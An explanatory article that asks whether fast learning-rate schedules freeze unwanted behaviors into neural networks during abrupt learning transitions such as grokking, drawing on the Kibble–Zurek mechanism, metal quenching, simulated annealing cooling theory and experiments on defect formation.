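# Do fast training schedules freeze in unwanted behaviors during learning phase transitions?

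## What would it mean for a training schedule to freeze in a flaw?

A phase transition is an abrupt change in the overall state of a system as a condition such as temperature varies. For example, water freezes and iron becomes magnetic when cooled far enough. A material that cools quickly through a transition can keep irregularities that slower cooling would have removed, and for one broad class of transitions, a theory called the Kibble–Zurek mechanism predicts how many. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, also go through abrupt changes while they learn. A network that has only memorized its training examples can, late in training, start to solve new ones. The question is whether a network that passes quickly through such a change keeps quirks or wrong rules that a slower passage would have avoided.

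Some unwanted behavior in trained networks comes from misgeneralization, in which the network learns a rule that fits the training data but gives bad results elsewhere. If the pace of training causes part of this, engineers could prevent that part by changing the schedule; otherwise, slower schedules would only use more computing time. Nobody appears to have published the direct experiment, which would vary how fast a deep network passes through a transition and count the flaws left behind. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and the answer depends a good deal on what "fast" and "frozen in" mean.

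### Metal, cooled quickly and slowly

Molten metal solidifies as many small crystals, each with its own orientation. Where two crystals meet, their rows of atoms don't line up. An introduction to defects from the University of Warwick describes these borders, called grain boundaries, as places where the atoms pack less neatly. Kirkpatrick (1984), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, gives the extreme example of "splat cooling", in which contact with a massive cold surface very rapidly draws energy out of a melt. The usual product is a glass, or at best a solid made of small grains. It keeps the disordered structure the fluid already had at the temperature where it became too stiff to rearrange.

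Kirkpatrick was writing about simulated annealing, a computer search method that makes large random changes at first and gradually fewer as an imaginary temperature falls. He advised cooling slowly through the range where the quantity being minimized drops steeply, because freezing happens there and slow cooling elsewhere gains little. Below that range, he advised cooling faster.

Vacancies, the sites where an atom is missing, are a measurable example of a frozen-in flaw. *Using Spinodal Decomposition to Investigate Diffusion Enhancement and Vacancy Population* reports that in aluminium at equilibrium, about one site in a thousand is empty near the melting point, but fewer than one in a hundred billion at room temperature. Quenching, or rapid cooling, preserves the high-temperature vacancies because the processes that would remove them are slow in cold metal, according to *An Ab Initio Study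 of Vacancies in Disordered Magnetic Systems*. For an iron–aluminium alloy, *Unexpected High Ductility of Fe40Al Alloys at Room Temperature* puts the critical cooling rate, above which the vacancies stay, at about 50 degrees per minute. Removing them later, at about 470 °C, takes several dozen hours.

Whether the structure left by fast cooling is a flaw depends on what the metal is for. Generations of swordsmiths quenched steel, or cooled it rapidly, on purpose to harden it. The University of Washington's *Metal processing* notes that most steels harden when heated and quenched, while annealing, or slow cooling, softens metal.

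### What engineers set when they train a network

A neural network computes its output from its input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples, such as the average squared difference between its outputs and the right answers. The goal of training is to find weights that give a low loss. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, so moving the weights a small step in the opposite direction lowers it.

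Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample, the batch, and draws a new batch for the next step. With θ for the weights, g for the estimated gradient and η for the learning rate, a step is

θ(next) = θ(now) − η · g

The learning rate sets how far the weights move. A larger batch size, B, makes the estimate less noisy, with the variance of the error in g shrinking roughly as 1/B. Many networks train with variants of SGD, such as Adam, which rescale the step separately for each weight.

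Weight decay steadily pulls weights toward zero. In a common version, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1, every weight loses 0.1% of its size at each step, so a weight that the data don't maintain shrinks to nearly zero within a few thousand steps. Weight decay is one form of regularization, the general name for pressures that favor simpler solutions.

Engineers seldom hold the learning rate constant. The plan by which it changes is the learning-rate schedule, and nearly all schedules begin with a warmup, a climb from near zero to the peak rate. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the reason: the gradients are large at the start and would otherwise make training unstable. After the warmup, a cosine schedule lowers the rate along half a wave,

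η(t) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min) · (1 + cos πs)

where s runs from 0 at the end of warmup to 1 at the end of the run. The rate falls gently, then steeply, then gently again. Engineers have to fix the length of the run beforehand, and *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) points out that a run resumed after its cosine has ended does worse than one whose cosine had the right length from the outset.

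Warmup-stable-decay avoids that problem. The learning rate climbs, stays at its peak for most of the run, and drops at the end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the emerging standard for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from bulk text. It gives typical proportions of 1–5% of the steps for warmup and the last 10–20% for decay. If lowering the rate counts as cooling, this schedule does nearly all of its cooling in a short final stretch.

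### The learning rate as a temperature

The case for the word rests on a short calculation. Follow SGD for n steps over a stretch where the true gradient hardly changes. The steady part of the motion adds up to nη times the gradient. The random errors partly cancel, and their total variance is nη²/B times the variance for a single example. Divide that by nη, the measure of progress, and η/B is left. For the same progress downhill, a higher learning rate or a smaller batch brings more random shaking, much as heat does for atoms. Hence the effective temperature:

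T_eff ∝ η/B

Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 at a fixed batch size lowers the temperature of training a hundredfold. In theory, raising the batch size a hundredfold at a fixed learning rate does the same, because the two settings enter the continuous approximation to SGD only as a ratio, as *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) observed.

The prediction held up well in one careful test. *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (Smith, Kindermans and colleagues, 2017) describes decaying the learning rate as simulated annealing. It reports training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, under three schedules. The first cut the learning rate by a factor of five at set points; the second kept the rate constant and multiplied the batch size by five at the same points; the third mixed the two. The three training curves were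 almost identical when plotted against the number of passes through the data, and so were the accuracies on unseen images.

The formula has limits, though. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) restricts it to special cases, such as noise of roughly equal strength in all directions. Sclocchi and Wyart (2023), in *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, describe a critical batch size above which the ratio no longer controls the dynamics. Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, use the same ratio as their temperature but stress that a network in training is out of equilibrium, so the ratio describes little beyond the size of the network's fluctuations. A bigger problem for the present question is that *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) measured an effective temperature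 of zero in the region where the training loss is zero. A network that has memorized its data is close to that region, so its effective temperature may already be very low, whatever its learning rate.

Unlike the temperature in a foundry, the learning rate also sets the time scale. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out this dual role in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*. Cutting the learning rate a hundredfold makes the network a hundred times colder and each step a hundred times shorter, so a network that looks frozen may only be moving slowly. Raising the batch size lowers the temperature without shortening the steps, which offers a way to separate the two effects, at least below Sclocchi and Wyart's critical batch size.

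### Grokking, an abrupt change in learning

The best-known abrupt change in a network's learning is grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues first reported in *Grokking* (2022). Their most dramatic example used division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. There, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. They trained a small network (two layers, about 400,000 weights) on half of the 9,312 entries in the full division table and held back the rest. They encoded each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input marked 49 as larger than 48. The network had to infer the missing entries from the given ones, as in a Sudoku.

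The network got nearly all the training entries right in under a thousand steps. On the held-back entries, it had almost no success until about step 100,000 and approached full accuracy only near step one million. In between, its loss on those entries had been getting worse. The researchers ran this example without weight decay to show how late the change can come. In other experiments, weight decay was the most effective aid they found, more than halving the amount of data needed for success compared with most other interventions. On another task, when the training set was near the smallest workable size, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the wait for success on held-back entries by 40–50%.

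*Omnigrok* (2022) later produced grokking on film reviews, molecules and images of digits, though the effect was usually weaker and the training set-up was somewhat unusual. Grokking is not known to be how large models ordinarily learn.

Power and colleagues report in their paper's appendix that they kept the learning rate constant after a ten-step warmup, although they mention that lowering it improved performance in some situations. This matters most for the comparison with metal, which solidifies because someone lowers the temperature. Their network changed state at fixed settings, after a long wait. They did not control the speed of the transition, so the original experiments don't provide fast and slow transitions to compare. An experimenter who wants to compare them has to alter one of several things while the change is under way.

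### Four meanings of "fast"

Lowering the learning rate over few steps is the closest match to a quench. Researchers have varied the speed of this decay directly, mostly to study its effect on the loss. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on training small language models, compared warmup-stable-decay runs that spent the last 10%, 20% or 30% of the run on the decay. The training losses were 3.234, 3.125 and 3.172, respectively. The shortest decay did worst, as the analogy would suggest, but the longest did not do best, and a run with no decay reached 3.188, better than the shortest. This makes a clear effect of cooling speed hard to identify. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an older language model, at a constant rate for 7,000 steps, then lowered the rate over 1,000 steps to a final value that they varied. A lower final rate gave a lower loss down to about 0.00005. Below that the loss rose again,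 which they attributed to the rate falling too fast for the weights to stay in equilibrium. Smith and colleagues, however, suspected that sudden drops could help by trapping a network in a "robust" minimum, which has a somewhat higher loss but gentler slopes around it.

A network that starts with a low learning rate is cold from the beginning, so there is no cooling to speed up. Experiments that compare low and high starting rates can show that temperature affects what a network learns, but they provide less evidence about the effect of cooling speed. A low rate also means shorter steps, so these comparisons need to account for how far each network has traveled.

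Engineers can also change the data or the regularization quickly, for example by switching a language model from bulk text to a small set of model answers, or by raising weight decay in the middle of a run. This changes the loss itself, and therefore which solutions are good. The nearest physical counterpart is a sudden change of pressure or magnetic field. A fast passage of this kind can happen at any temperature.

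In everyday speech, fast training usually means a high learning rate. At a given batch size, a higher learning rate adds noise, which makes training "hotter" in the physical analogy. This is the opposite of a quench, because the noise gives the network more chances to leave a poor arrangement. Training can also be sped up without adding noise. Smith and colleagues raised the starting learning rate and the batch size fivefold each, then cooled mainly by enlarging the batch. This cut the number of steps from about 80,000 to under 6,500, while the noise level followed the original schedule and the median accuracy stayed within a tenth of a percentage point. Training can also be too hot. Power and colleagues found that their networks generalized only when the learning rate was in a fairly narrow window, within a factor of ten. However, failing because of too much heat is different from having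 a flaw frozen in.

### Three tests for a frozen-in flaw

A flaw counts as frozen in by a fast schedule only if it depends on how quickly training passes through the transition. The cleanest comparison takes two copies of a network from the same starting point to the same final settings and varies only the ramp time, the time over which the setting changes. This is hard to do because a slower ramp means either more training in total or less time at the settings before and after it, and either difference could itself produce a better network. The *IMU-1* comparison has this weakness, since a longer decay left fewer steps at the peak learning rate.

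The flaw must also survive equal further training at the same final settings. Without this requirement, a network that has merely fallen behind would count as damaged. At step 10,000, Power and colleagues' network gave correct answers for the half of the table it was trained on and for almost none of the rest, yet more of the same training fixed this. Liu and colleagues work out a simple version of such a lag, for a network in a single smooth valley of the loss after a sudden drop in the learning rate. The excess loss shrinks as exp(−2aηt), where a is the steepness of the valley, η the new learning rate and t the number of steps. With a tenth of the learning rate, the network still recovers, but it takes ten times as many steps. The final settings must still allow learning, because every flaw would survive at a learning rate of zero. Even then, whether a flaw survives depends on how long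 training continues. Similarly, the vacancies in the iron–aluminium alloy do leave at 470 °C if the metal stays there for a few days. A flaw that outlasts any affordable amount of further training is persistent enough for practical purposes.

Finally, the flaw must show in behavior. Metallurgists can meet this requirement easily because, in the same alloy, hardness rises in proportion to the concentration of vacancies. In networks, the link between flaws and behavior is much less direct. Two networks can have different weights and give the same answers, and a gap of a tenth of a point in the loss, like the one between the *IMU-1* runs, may reflect slightly worse predictions overall rather than a specific unwanted behavior. Evidence of a frozen-in flaw would be something a user could encounter, such as a wrong rule applied to unfamiliar inputs or an old habit that retraining fails to remove.

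## How does a fast passage through a phase transition leave defects in matter?

The Kibble–Zurek mechanism, which began as a speculation about the early universe, explains defects by comparing how fast the temperature changes with how fast the material can rearrange itself. Near some transitions, the material rearranges so slowly that it falls behind any steady temperature change for a while, however slow the change is. Distant regions then order independently, and defects can form where mismatched regions meet.

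### From the Big Bang to liquid helium

Kibble (1976), in *Topology of cosmic domains and strings*, asked what happened as the universe cooled after the Big Bang. Some theories of particle physics contain a field whose average value is zero at high temperatures and non-zero below a critical temperature. This average is an order parameter, a number near zero on one side of a transition and clearly non-zero on the other. All the possible non-zero values are equally likely, so small random fluctuations determine which one a region takes. Regions far enough apart can't influence each other before they settle, so they take their values independently.

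If the order parameter can settle at only two values, plus and minus, it has to pass through zero between a plus region and a minus region, so a thin wall of the old, disordered phase survives there. If the possible values form a circle, like the directions of a compass needle, neighboring regions can usually blend. But sometimes the direction makes a full turn along a loop around the line where several regions meet. Smooth blending cannot undo a full turn, so a thread of disordered phase stays trapped in the middle. Kibble estimated that one in four of the edges where three regions meet would hold such a thread, called a "cosmic string". Walls and strings are both defects, places where regions that ordered independently fail to match.

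Large, ordinary magnets also divide into domains, but because this lowers their energy, they would do it however slowly they cooled. In Kibble's models, the state of lowest energy is uniform, and the walls and strings exist only because the ordering was incomplete.

Kibble first estimated the size of the regions from the temperature below which heat could no longer easily return a region's order parameter to zero. This estimate did not involve the rate of cooling. Wojciech Zurek added the rate to the theory and proposed a way to test it in the laboratory. Zurek (1985), in *Cosmological experiments in superfluid helium?*, proposed dropping the pressure on liquid helium so quickly that it turned superfluid, a state in which it flows without friction. The order parameter of a superfluid can point in any direction around a circle, and the counterparts of cosmic strings are tiny whirlpools, or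 vortices. In a ring-shaped container of circumference C, with domains of size d, the random mismatches between domains add up to roughly √(C/d). Zurek calculated that this could make the liquid flow around the ring at a measurable speed, of the order of millimeters per second. Zurek (1995), in *Cosmological Experiments in Superfluids and Superconductors*, explained that the size of the domains in this revised theory depends on when the material stops keeping up with the cooling.

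### Deriving the size of the domains

Let ε be the distance from the critical point, the setting at which the transition happens. It is negative before the transition and positive afterwards. For cooling, ε = (T_c − T)/T_c, where T is the temperature and T_c is the critical temperature.

In a continuous transition, the order parameter grows smoothly from zero, and two other quantities grow without limit as ε approaches zero. The correlation length, ξ, is the distance over which fluctuations in the material tend to line up. The relaxation time, τ, is the time the material needs to return to equilibrium after a disturbance:

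ξ = ξ₀ · |ε|^(−ν)

τ = τ₀ · |ε|^(−zν)

The length ξ₀ and the time τ₀ depend on the material, but the exponents ν and z are the same for whole families of materials, regardless of their atomic details. Physicists call the growth of τ critical slowing down. It happens because, close to the critical point, the forces that restore equilibrium become very weak and the fluctuations extend over larger regions, which take longer to change.

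Now let an experimenter change the temperature at a steady rate, so that

ε = t/τ_Q

where t is the time measured from the critical point and τ_Q is the ramp time. A large τ_Q means a slow ramp. Long before the transition, the relaxation time is much shorter than the time left, and the material keeps up. Close to the transition, the relaxation time is longer than the time left, and it can't. The changeover comes when the two are equal, at a time t̂ before the critical point:

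τ₀ · (τ_Q/t̂)^(zν) = t̂

Solving for t̂ gives the freeze-out time:

t̂ = (τ₀ · τ_Q^(zν))^(1/(1+zν))

From t̂ before the critical point until about t̂ after it, the order parameter lags behind the changing conditions. "Frozen" is a loose word for this, because only the large-scale order fails to keep up. Del Campo and Zurek (2013) point out in *Universality of Phase Transition Dynamics* that the atoms keep moving and may even stay in equilibrium locally.

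Dividing t̂ by τ_Q gives the distance from the critical point at which the material falls behind:

ε̂ = (τ₀/τ_Q)^(1/(1+zν))

The correlation length at that distance is the predicted size of the domains:

ξ̂ = ξ₀ · (τ_Q/τ₀)^(ν/(1+zν))

With a slower ramp, the material gets closer to the critical point before it falls out of equilibrium. The correlation length there, ξ̂, is greater, so the domains are larger. The theory assumes about one piece of defect per domain. The number of point defects along a line is then proportional to 1/ξ̂, and the density of vortex lines in a three-dimensional liquid is proportional to 1/ξ̂².

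### How much does a slower ramp help?

The simplest example is a long line of material with two ordered states, plus and minus. The defects are kinks, points where the order parameter changes sign. In the standard approximation, where each part of the material responds to the average of the rest, ν = 1/2 and z = 2. Then zν = 1, and the formulas reduce to

t̂ = √(τ₀ · τ_Q)

ξ̂ = ξ₀ · (τ_Q/τ₀)^(1/4)

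With a ramp time of 10,000 τ₀, the material falls behind 100 τ₀ before the critical point, when it is 1% away, and the domains are about 10 ξ₀ long. A line 10,000 ξ₀ long should therefore hold about 1,000 kinks. Because the number of kinks falls only as τ_Q^(−1/4), halving it to 500 requires a ramp 16 times slower, and cutting it to 100 requires one 10,000 times slower. Speed has such a weak effect in this example that someone comparing a ramp with another twice as slow would have to detect a difference of only 16%.

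The density of some other defects depends more strongly on the speed of the ramp. A superfluid in three dimensions has ν ≈ 2/3 and z ≈ 3/2, so the size of its domains scales as τ_Q^(1/3) and the density of its vortices as τ_Q^(−2/3). Reducing the vortex density tenfold therefore requires a ramp about 32 times slower.

The formula predicts the absolute number of defects less reliably than it predicts the powers. Del Campo and Zurek report that it usually predicts too many defects, and that multiplying ξ̂ by a factor of about 5 to 10, depending on the model, gives a better estimate. The line above would then hold 100 to 200 kinks rather than 1,000. So physicists usually test the theory by varying the ramp time and checking how the number of defects changes.

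### Kinks in a simulated line

The ramp time is easy to vary in a computer simulation. Suzuki and Zurek (2024), in *Dynamics of the order parameter in symmetry breaking phase transitions*, simulated a line of 4,096 points. The order parameter at each point behaves like a ball in a valley. Small random kicks move the ball, and neighboring points pull it toward their own values. As ε passes through zero, the bottom of the valley rises into a hump with a new valley on each side. Each ball rolls into one of the new valleys, and a kink forms wherever a stretch of balls that rolled left meets a stretch that rolled right.

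The results are averages over 15 runs. With strong friction, the number of kinks fell as τ_Q^(−0.27), close to the predicted exponent of −1/4. With very weak friction, the inertia of the order parameter controls how fast it responds. The relaxation time then grows more slowly near the critical point (z = 1 instead of 2), and the theory predicts an exponent of −1/3. The simulation gave −0.31.

A line with intermediate friction was a harder test, because the theory predicts a switch from one power to the other at a ramp time of about 125 in the model's units. The measured power was −0.34 for ramp times from 4 to 128 and −0.27 for ramp times from 128 to 16,384.

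Suzuki and Zurek (2025), in *Deconstructing symmetry breaking dynamics*, investigated why the scaling works so well. They removed the spatial part and the noise from the equation, leaving a single ball in a changing valley. The time at which the ball begins its rapid move into a new valley grew as τ_Q^0.46 with strong friction and τ_Q^0.32 with weak friction, close to the predicted exponents of 1/2 and 1/3. That time depended only logarithmically on where the ball started, and therefore on the strength of the noise, so a noisier material falls behind for nearly as long as a quiet one. The shape of the valley does matter, according to preliminary results mentioned in their 2024 paper, in which the predicted number of defects was no longer accurate for potentials very different from the standard one.

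### What happened in the laboratory

The theory is harder to test in real materials. Because the predicted powers are small, experimenters have to vary the speed over a wide range. Fast cooling also tends to be uneven, which can suppress defects, and it can stir a liquid, creating vortices that the theory doesn't describe.

Navon, Gaunt and colleagues (2014), in *Critical Dynamics of Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in a Homogeneous Bose gas*, avoided most of these problems. They held a few hundred thousand rubidium atoms in a uniform trap made of light, 26 thousandths of a millimeter long, and cooled the gas from about 170 billionths of a degree above absolute zero to below 10 billionths. The atoms begin to condense into a single quantum state at around 70 billionths, a transition in the same family as superfluid helium's. The order parameter again has a direction, the phase of the quantum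 wave. To measure the distance over which the phase stayed the same, they used pulses of light to make two slightly shifted copies of the cloud and let them interfere.

Domain size grew as the ramp time to the power 0.35 ± 0.04. The predicted exponent for this family of transitions is 1/3, while the simpler average-based approximation gives 1/4.

They also tested the freeze-out directly by following a 3.2-second cooling schedule until the gas had passed the critical point, then switching abruptly to their fastest cooling. The domains were the same size whether the switch came right after the transition or up to about half a second later, which matches the freeze-out time they had estimated from other runs. Without the switch, cooling that lasted more than about a second produced larger domains than the formula predicts, because the domains had time to merge before the measurement. With more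 than about five seconds of cooling, the entire cloud was a single domain.

Other experiments have given more mixed results. The table compares this experiment with others from two reviews, one by del Campo and Zurek and the earlier *Phase-transition dynamics in the lab and the universe* (Kibble, 2007).

| System | Quantity measured | Predicted power of ramp time | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|
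| Rubidium gas | Size of domains | 1/3 | 0.35 ± 0.04 |
| Striped pattern in laser light | Number of defects | −1/2 | −0.50 ± 0.04 |
| Convection cells in a heated fluid | Number of defects | −1/2 | −0.27 ± 0.05 |
| Small superconducting junctions | Chance of trapping one defect | −1/4, later revised to −1/2 | About −0.5 |
| Short chains of ions | Chance of one kink | About −8/3, with extra assumptions | −2.68 ± 0.06 and −2.7 ± 0.3 |

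The laser and the heated fluid both need a constant supply of energy to maintain their patterns, so neither is near equilibrium. Del Campo and Zurek warn that the theory may hold only approximately for such systems. The convection experimenters raised a similar caveat about their own result, saying that a simple order parameter probably describes their fluid poorly.

Experiments on superconducting junctions support the theory less clearly. The first measurements agreed with the predicted power of −1/4, but better ones gave −1/2. Zurek later argued that the original prediction had confused two ways of measuring the defects, which scale differently when the device is smaller than a single domain. The corrected calculation fits the data but was made after the measurements.

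In the ion chains, the transition starts in the middle, where the ions are closest together, and spreads outward. If it spreads slowly enough, the part that orders first can pass its arrangement on to its neighbors, and no kink forms. Slowing the ramp therefore reduces kinks much more than it would in a uniform line. Under the measured power law, a ramp about 30% slower halves the chance of a kink. But the chains had only 16 to about 29 ions, and del Campo and Zurek doubt whether the theory applies cleanly to such small systems.

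Experiments with helium-4, the liquid Zurek had proposed for the test, did not support the theory. According to Kibble's review, a group at the University of Lancaster seemed to find vortices in 1994, but the rush of liquid during the expansion might have made them, and an improved experiment in 1998 found none. Hendry, Lawson and McClintock (2000), members of the group, published *Does the Kibble mechanism operate in liquid He-4?* The usual explanation is that the vortices vanish before anyone can detect them. Vortices did appear, however, in two experiments published in 1996 on helium-3, a lighter form of the element. Neutrons heated small spots of the superfluid above the critical temperature, and vortices appeared as the spots cooled. The experimenters could vary the cooling rate only slightly, so they showed that defects form but gave only indirect evidence about the effect of cooling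 speed.

In the crystal YMnO₃, very fast cooling, at up to about 100 degrees per second, produced fewer defects than slower cooling, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Del Campo and Zurek had no explanation for this in 2013. The simulations and the rubidium gas experiment strongly support the predicted power law where the material fits the theory's assumptions. The other experiments show that real systems often depart from those assumptions in ways that change the power in that law and occasionally reverse the effect.

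### When does the pattern become fixed?

If defects form because the material falls behind near the critical point, their positions should depend on what happens there. Suzuki, Li and Zurek (2026), in *Machine learning topological defect formation*, tested this with a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time. They simulated the line of balls and valleys thousands of times, trained the network on 3,000 of the runs, and tested it on 100 new runs. For each run, the network received 11 successive snapshots of the line from a short interval and had to predict the final pattern of kinks.

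The network predicted both the number of kinks and their positions with high accuracy from snapshots taken after the critical point but well before the end of the freeze-out. The error in the positions was calculated only for runs where the network got the number right. The fluctuations at that stage are far too small for a person to pick out the future kinks. The network could predict part of the pattern from snapshots taken shortly before the critical point, but much earlier ones were of little use. When time was measured in units of the freeze-out time, the errors for different ramp times fell along nearly the same curve, as the Kibble–Zurek theory suggests. Other network designs gave the same behavior, so it probably reflects the physics of the line.

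The changing valley explains why. Before the critical point, the order parameter sits at the bottom of a single valley, which pulls every fluctuation back to zero. At the critical point the bottom is flat, and random kicks leave a mark. Afterwards the flat place becomes a hump, and any small displacement grows. With strong friction, a displacement x₀ at the critical point grows approximately as

x(t) = x₀ · exp(t²/(4ητ_Q))

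where η is the friction. For η = 1 and a ramp time of 128, a displacement already present at the critical point is about 130 times larger by t = 50. One that arrives at t = 40 has grown only about sixfold by then. The early kicks have a head start that later ones of the same size rarely overcome.

The number of defects therefore depends most on the speed at the critical point. A schedule that is slow on average can still leave many defects if it passes through that region quickly. In the rubidium experiment, speeding up just afterwards did not change the size of the domains. For similar reasons, Kirkpatrick advised reserving slow cooling in simulated annealing for the temperature range where freezing happens. The prediction experiment used only a one-dimensional simulation, though, and its successful forecast shows that information about the kinks is present early but doesn't rule out that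 something later could move or remove them.

### Four conditions

The derivation assumes a continuous transition, local interactions across an extended system, several equally good ordered states, and a control parameter ramped from outside the system.

The theory requires a continuous transition because the freeze-out time depends on how the correlation length and relaxation time grow near the critical point. First-order transitions, in which the order parameter jumps, need a somewhat different theory. A matching power law does not prove that a transition is continuous. Defect spacing in ErMnO₃, a relative of the crystal that gave the backward result, grew roughly as the theory predicts, but the type of transition in ErMnO₃ was still unclear when del Campo and Zurek wrote their review.

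When interactions are local, each part of the material responds to its immediate surroundings, so order takes time to spread. Distant regions can settle independently only because of this delay, and Kibble's original argument explicitly assumed that no long-range forces act between domains. The system must also be much larger than a domain, or it will usually contain at most one defect and the formula for defect density will not apply. The transition should also happen nearly everywhere at once, because if it spreads slowly, the arrangement of the first ordered region has time to spread to the rest.

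If one ordered state were clearly better than the others, every region would tend toward it and the mismatches would disappear. Kibble concluded that in a universe with even a slight preference for one of two states, the preferred state would eventually take over, removing the walls. If the states are equally good, defects still don't survive where neighboring regions can blend smoothly. Kinks and vortices last because smoothing alone can't remove them, although they can meet and cancel.

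The ramp time is meaningful in the derivation because the experimenter sets the rate at which ε changes, regardless of what the material does. An experiment at the Technion in Israel shows that random mismatches can arise even when this rate plays no role. Physicists there built a superconducting loop from 214 sections joined by weak links. When they cooled it, each section took its own phase at random, and the loop trapped about as much magnetic flux as a random walk of 214 steps would predict. The links alone fixed the number of domains, so slower cooling would not have reduced it.

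## How slowly must a system cool to avoid getting stuck, and does training cool in that sense?

A system can get stuck even without boundaries between mismatched regions. It may settle in a metastable state, which is not the best available but is separated from better states by a barrier. Only a large random fluctuation can carry the system over the barrier, and cooling makes large fluctuations rare. Mathematicians have proved how slowly a system must cool to be sure of escaping, and that rate is far too slow for any real computation. Whether this matters for neural networks depends on whether training has such barriers and whether its noise acts like heat.

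### Waiting to cross a barrier

Simulated annealing, the search method Kirkpatrick was writing about, shows the problem in a simple form. *Simulated Annealing* (Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, 1992) describes a procedure that proposes a small random change to the current arrangement at each step. It accepts any change that lowers the objective, and accepts one that raises the objective by δ with probability exp(−δ/T), where T is a parameter called the temperature. For δ = 1, that probability is 37% at T = 1 but only about 1 in 22,000 at T = 0.1.

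If the temperature T stays constant for long enough, the computer visits each arrangement with a frequency proportional to exp(−J/T), where J is the quantity being minimized. At a low temperature it would therefore spend nearly all its time in the best arrangements. But reaching these frequencies can take extremely long when T is low, so the search starts hot and cools gradually.

To leave a metastable state behind a barrier of height ΔE, the system needs a run of uphill moves, which has a probability of about exp(−ΔE/T) per attempt. The typical wait is

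t_escape ≈ t₀ · exp(ΔE/T)

where t₀ is the time one attempt takes. This is the Arrhenius law, which chemists use for the speed of reactions. Suppose the barrier is 1 and the computer has a million steps, each of which counts as one attempt. Escape becomes unlikely once exp(1/T) exceeds a million, at T = 1/ln(1,000,000) ≈ 0.072. A hundred times more steps lower this freezing temperature only to 0.054, and halving it would take a million million steps.

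The benefit of the extra time depends on how much worse the metastable state is. Suppose the value being minimized is 0.2 higher there than in the best state, and the odds between the two states stop changing at the freezing temperature. The computer then ends in the worse state about 6% of the time with a million steps and 2.5% of the time with a hundred million. Slower cooling helps little when the two states are almost equally good. With a difference of only 0.02, the computer ends in the worse state 43% of the time with a million steps and 41% of the time with a hundred million.

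### Schedules that guarantee success

Geman and Geman (1984), in *Stochastic Relaxation, Gibbs Distributions, and the Bayesian Restoration of Images*, used annealing to clean up noisy pictures and proved what they believed was the first guarantee of its kind. Let N be the number of sites the computer updates, such as the pixels of a picture, and D the difference between the highest and lowest possible cost. If the temperature falls to zero but, after some early point, never drops below

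T(t) = N · D / log t

at the t-th update, then the probability of having reached a best arrangement tends to 1, whatever the starting point. With N = 20,000 and D = 1, they calculated, reaching T = 0.5 would take e^40,000 updates, a number with more than 17,000 digits. They cooled from about 4 to 0.5 in 300 to 1,000 passes over the picture instead, and got good restorations.

Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, found the exact condition. The depth of a local minimum is the smallest climb that leads from it to something better. Let d* be the greatest depth of any local minimum that isn't the best overall. A schedule T₁, T₂, T₃, … that falls to zero succeeds if and only if

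exp(−d*/T₁) + exp(−d*/T₂) + exp(−d*/T₃) + … = ∞

Each term is roughly the chance of escaping from the deepest trap at that step, so if the sum is infinite, the system never stops having chances to escape. For the schedule T_k = c/log(k+1), the terms are (k+1)^(−d*/c), and they add up to infinity exactly when c is at least d*. This condition depends on the height of the climb out of the trap, not on how bad the trap is. Iambartsev's lecture slides *Simulated Annealing* reproduce an example of Hajek's with traps of depth 5, 6 and 2, for which c must be at least 6. With c = 6, the temperature reaches 0.5 after about 160,000 steps but takes about 10^26 steps to reach 0.1.

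No practical schedule meets the condition. A popular one multiplies the temperature by a fixed factor just below 1 at every step, which makes the terms shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. A run of fixed length can't meet the condition, so no learning-rate schedule that an engineer could use meets it either.

Failing the condition only removes the guarantee. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis call such long-run bounds "largely irrelevant" because their constants are often larger than the number of possible arrangements, so the bounds can't show that annealing beats trying every arrangement in turn. A state can also be easy to leave if there are very many ways out of it, even when each is unlikely. The choice of schedule still matters somewhat in practice. In a comparison they cite, three cooling schedules were used to split a network of points into two groups, and the quality of the solutions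 differed by up to 10%.

### Defects that heal after the transition

Defects that form at a phase transition don't always last either. In many materials, domains keep growing after the transition as their walls straighten and small regions shrink away, a process called coarsening. The rubidium gas coarsened when the cooling took more than about a second.

Weinberg, Xu and Sandvik (2025), in *Defects and their Time Scales in Quantum and Classical Annealing*, measured how long different defects last in the Ising model, a standard simplified magnet. Their model is a square grid, L points wide, where each point is either up or down and neighbors that differ raise the energy. Above a temperature of about 2.27 the grid is disordered, and below it most points share one direction. The researchers joined opposite edges so that the grid had no border, then lowered the temperature at a steady rate to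 zero.

Some runs ended with an island of the minority direction, and others with a straight or diagonal stripe that wrapped around the grid. Below the transition, the time a defect takes to disappear grows with grid size at a different rate for each type.

| Defect | Time to disappear | Increase when the grid is twice as wide | What controls how many remain after the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island | L² | 4 times | Time spent below the transition |
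| Straight stripe | L³ | 8 times | Time spent below the transition |
| Diagonal stripe | About L^3.42 | About 11 times | Speed of passage through the transition |

The last column comes from a comparison with the Kibble–Zurek time, the ramp time needed to keep the whole grid in equilibrium up to the critical point. In this model, that time grows as L^3.17. Islands and straight stripes disappear faster than that, so a ramp can be too quick for equilibrium at the transition and still remove them afterwards. The ramp speed affects how many remain by changing how quickly they disappear below the transition. A diagonal stripe lasts longer than the Kibble–Zurek time. Most diagonal stripes that disappear do so just below the critical point, and the chance of finding one at the end of the ramp still follows the Kibble–Zurek formula.

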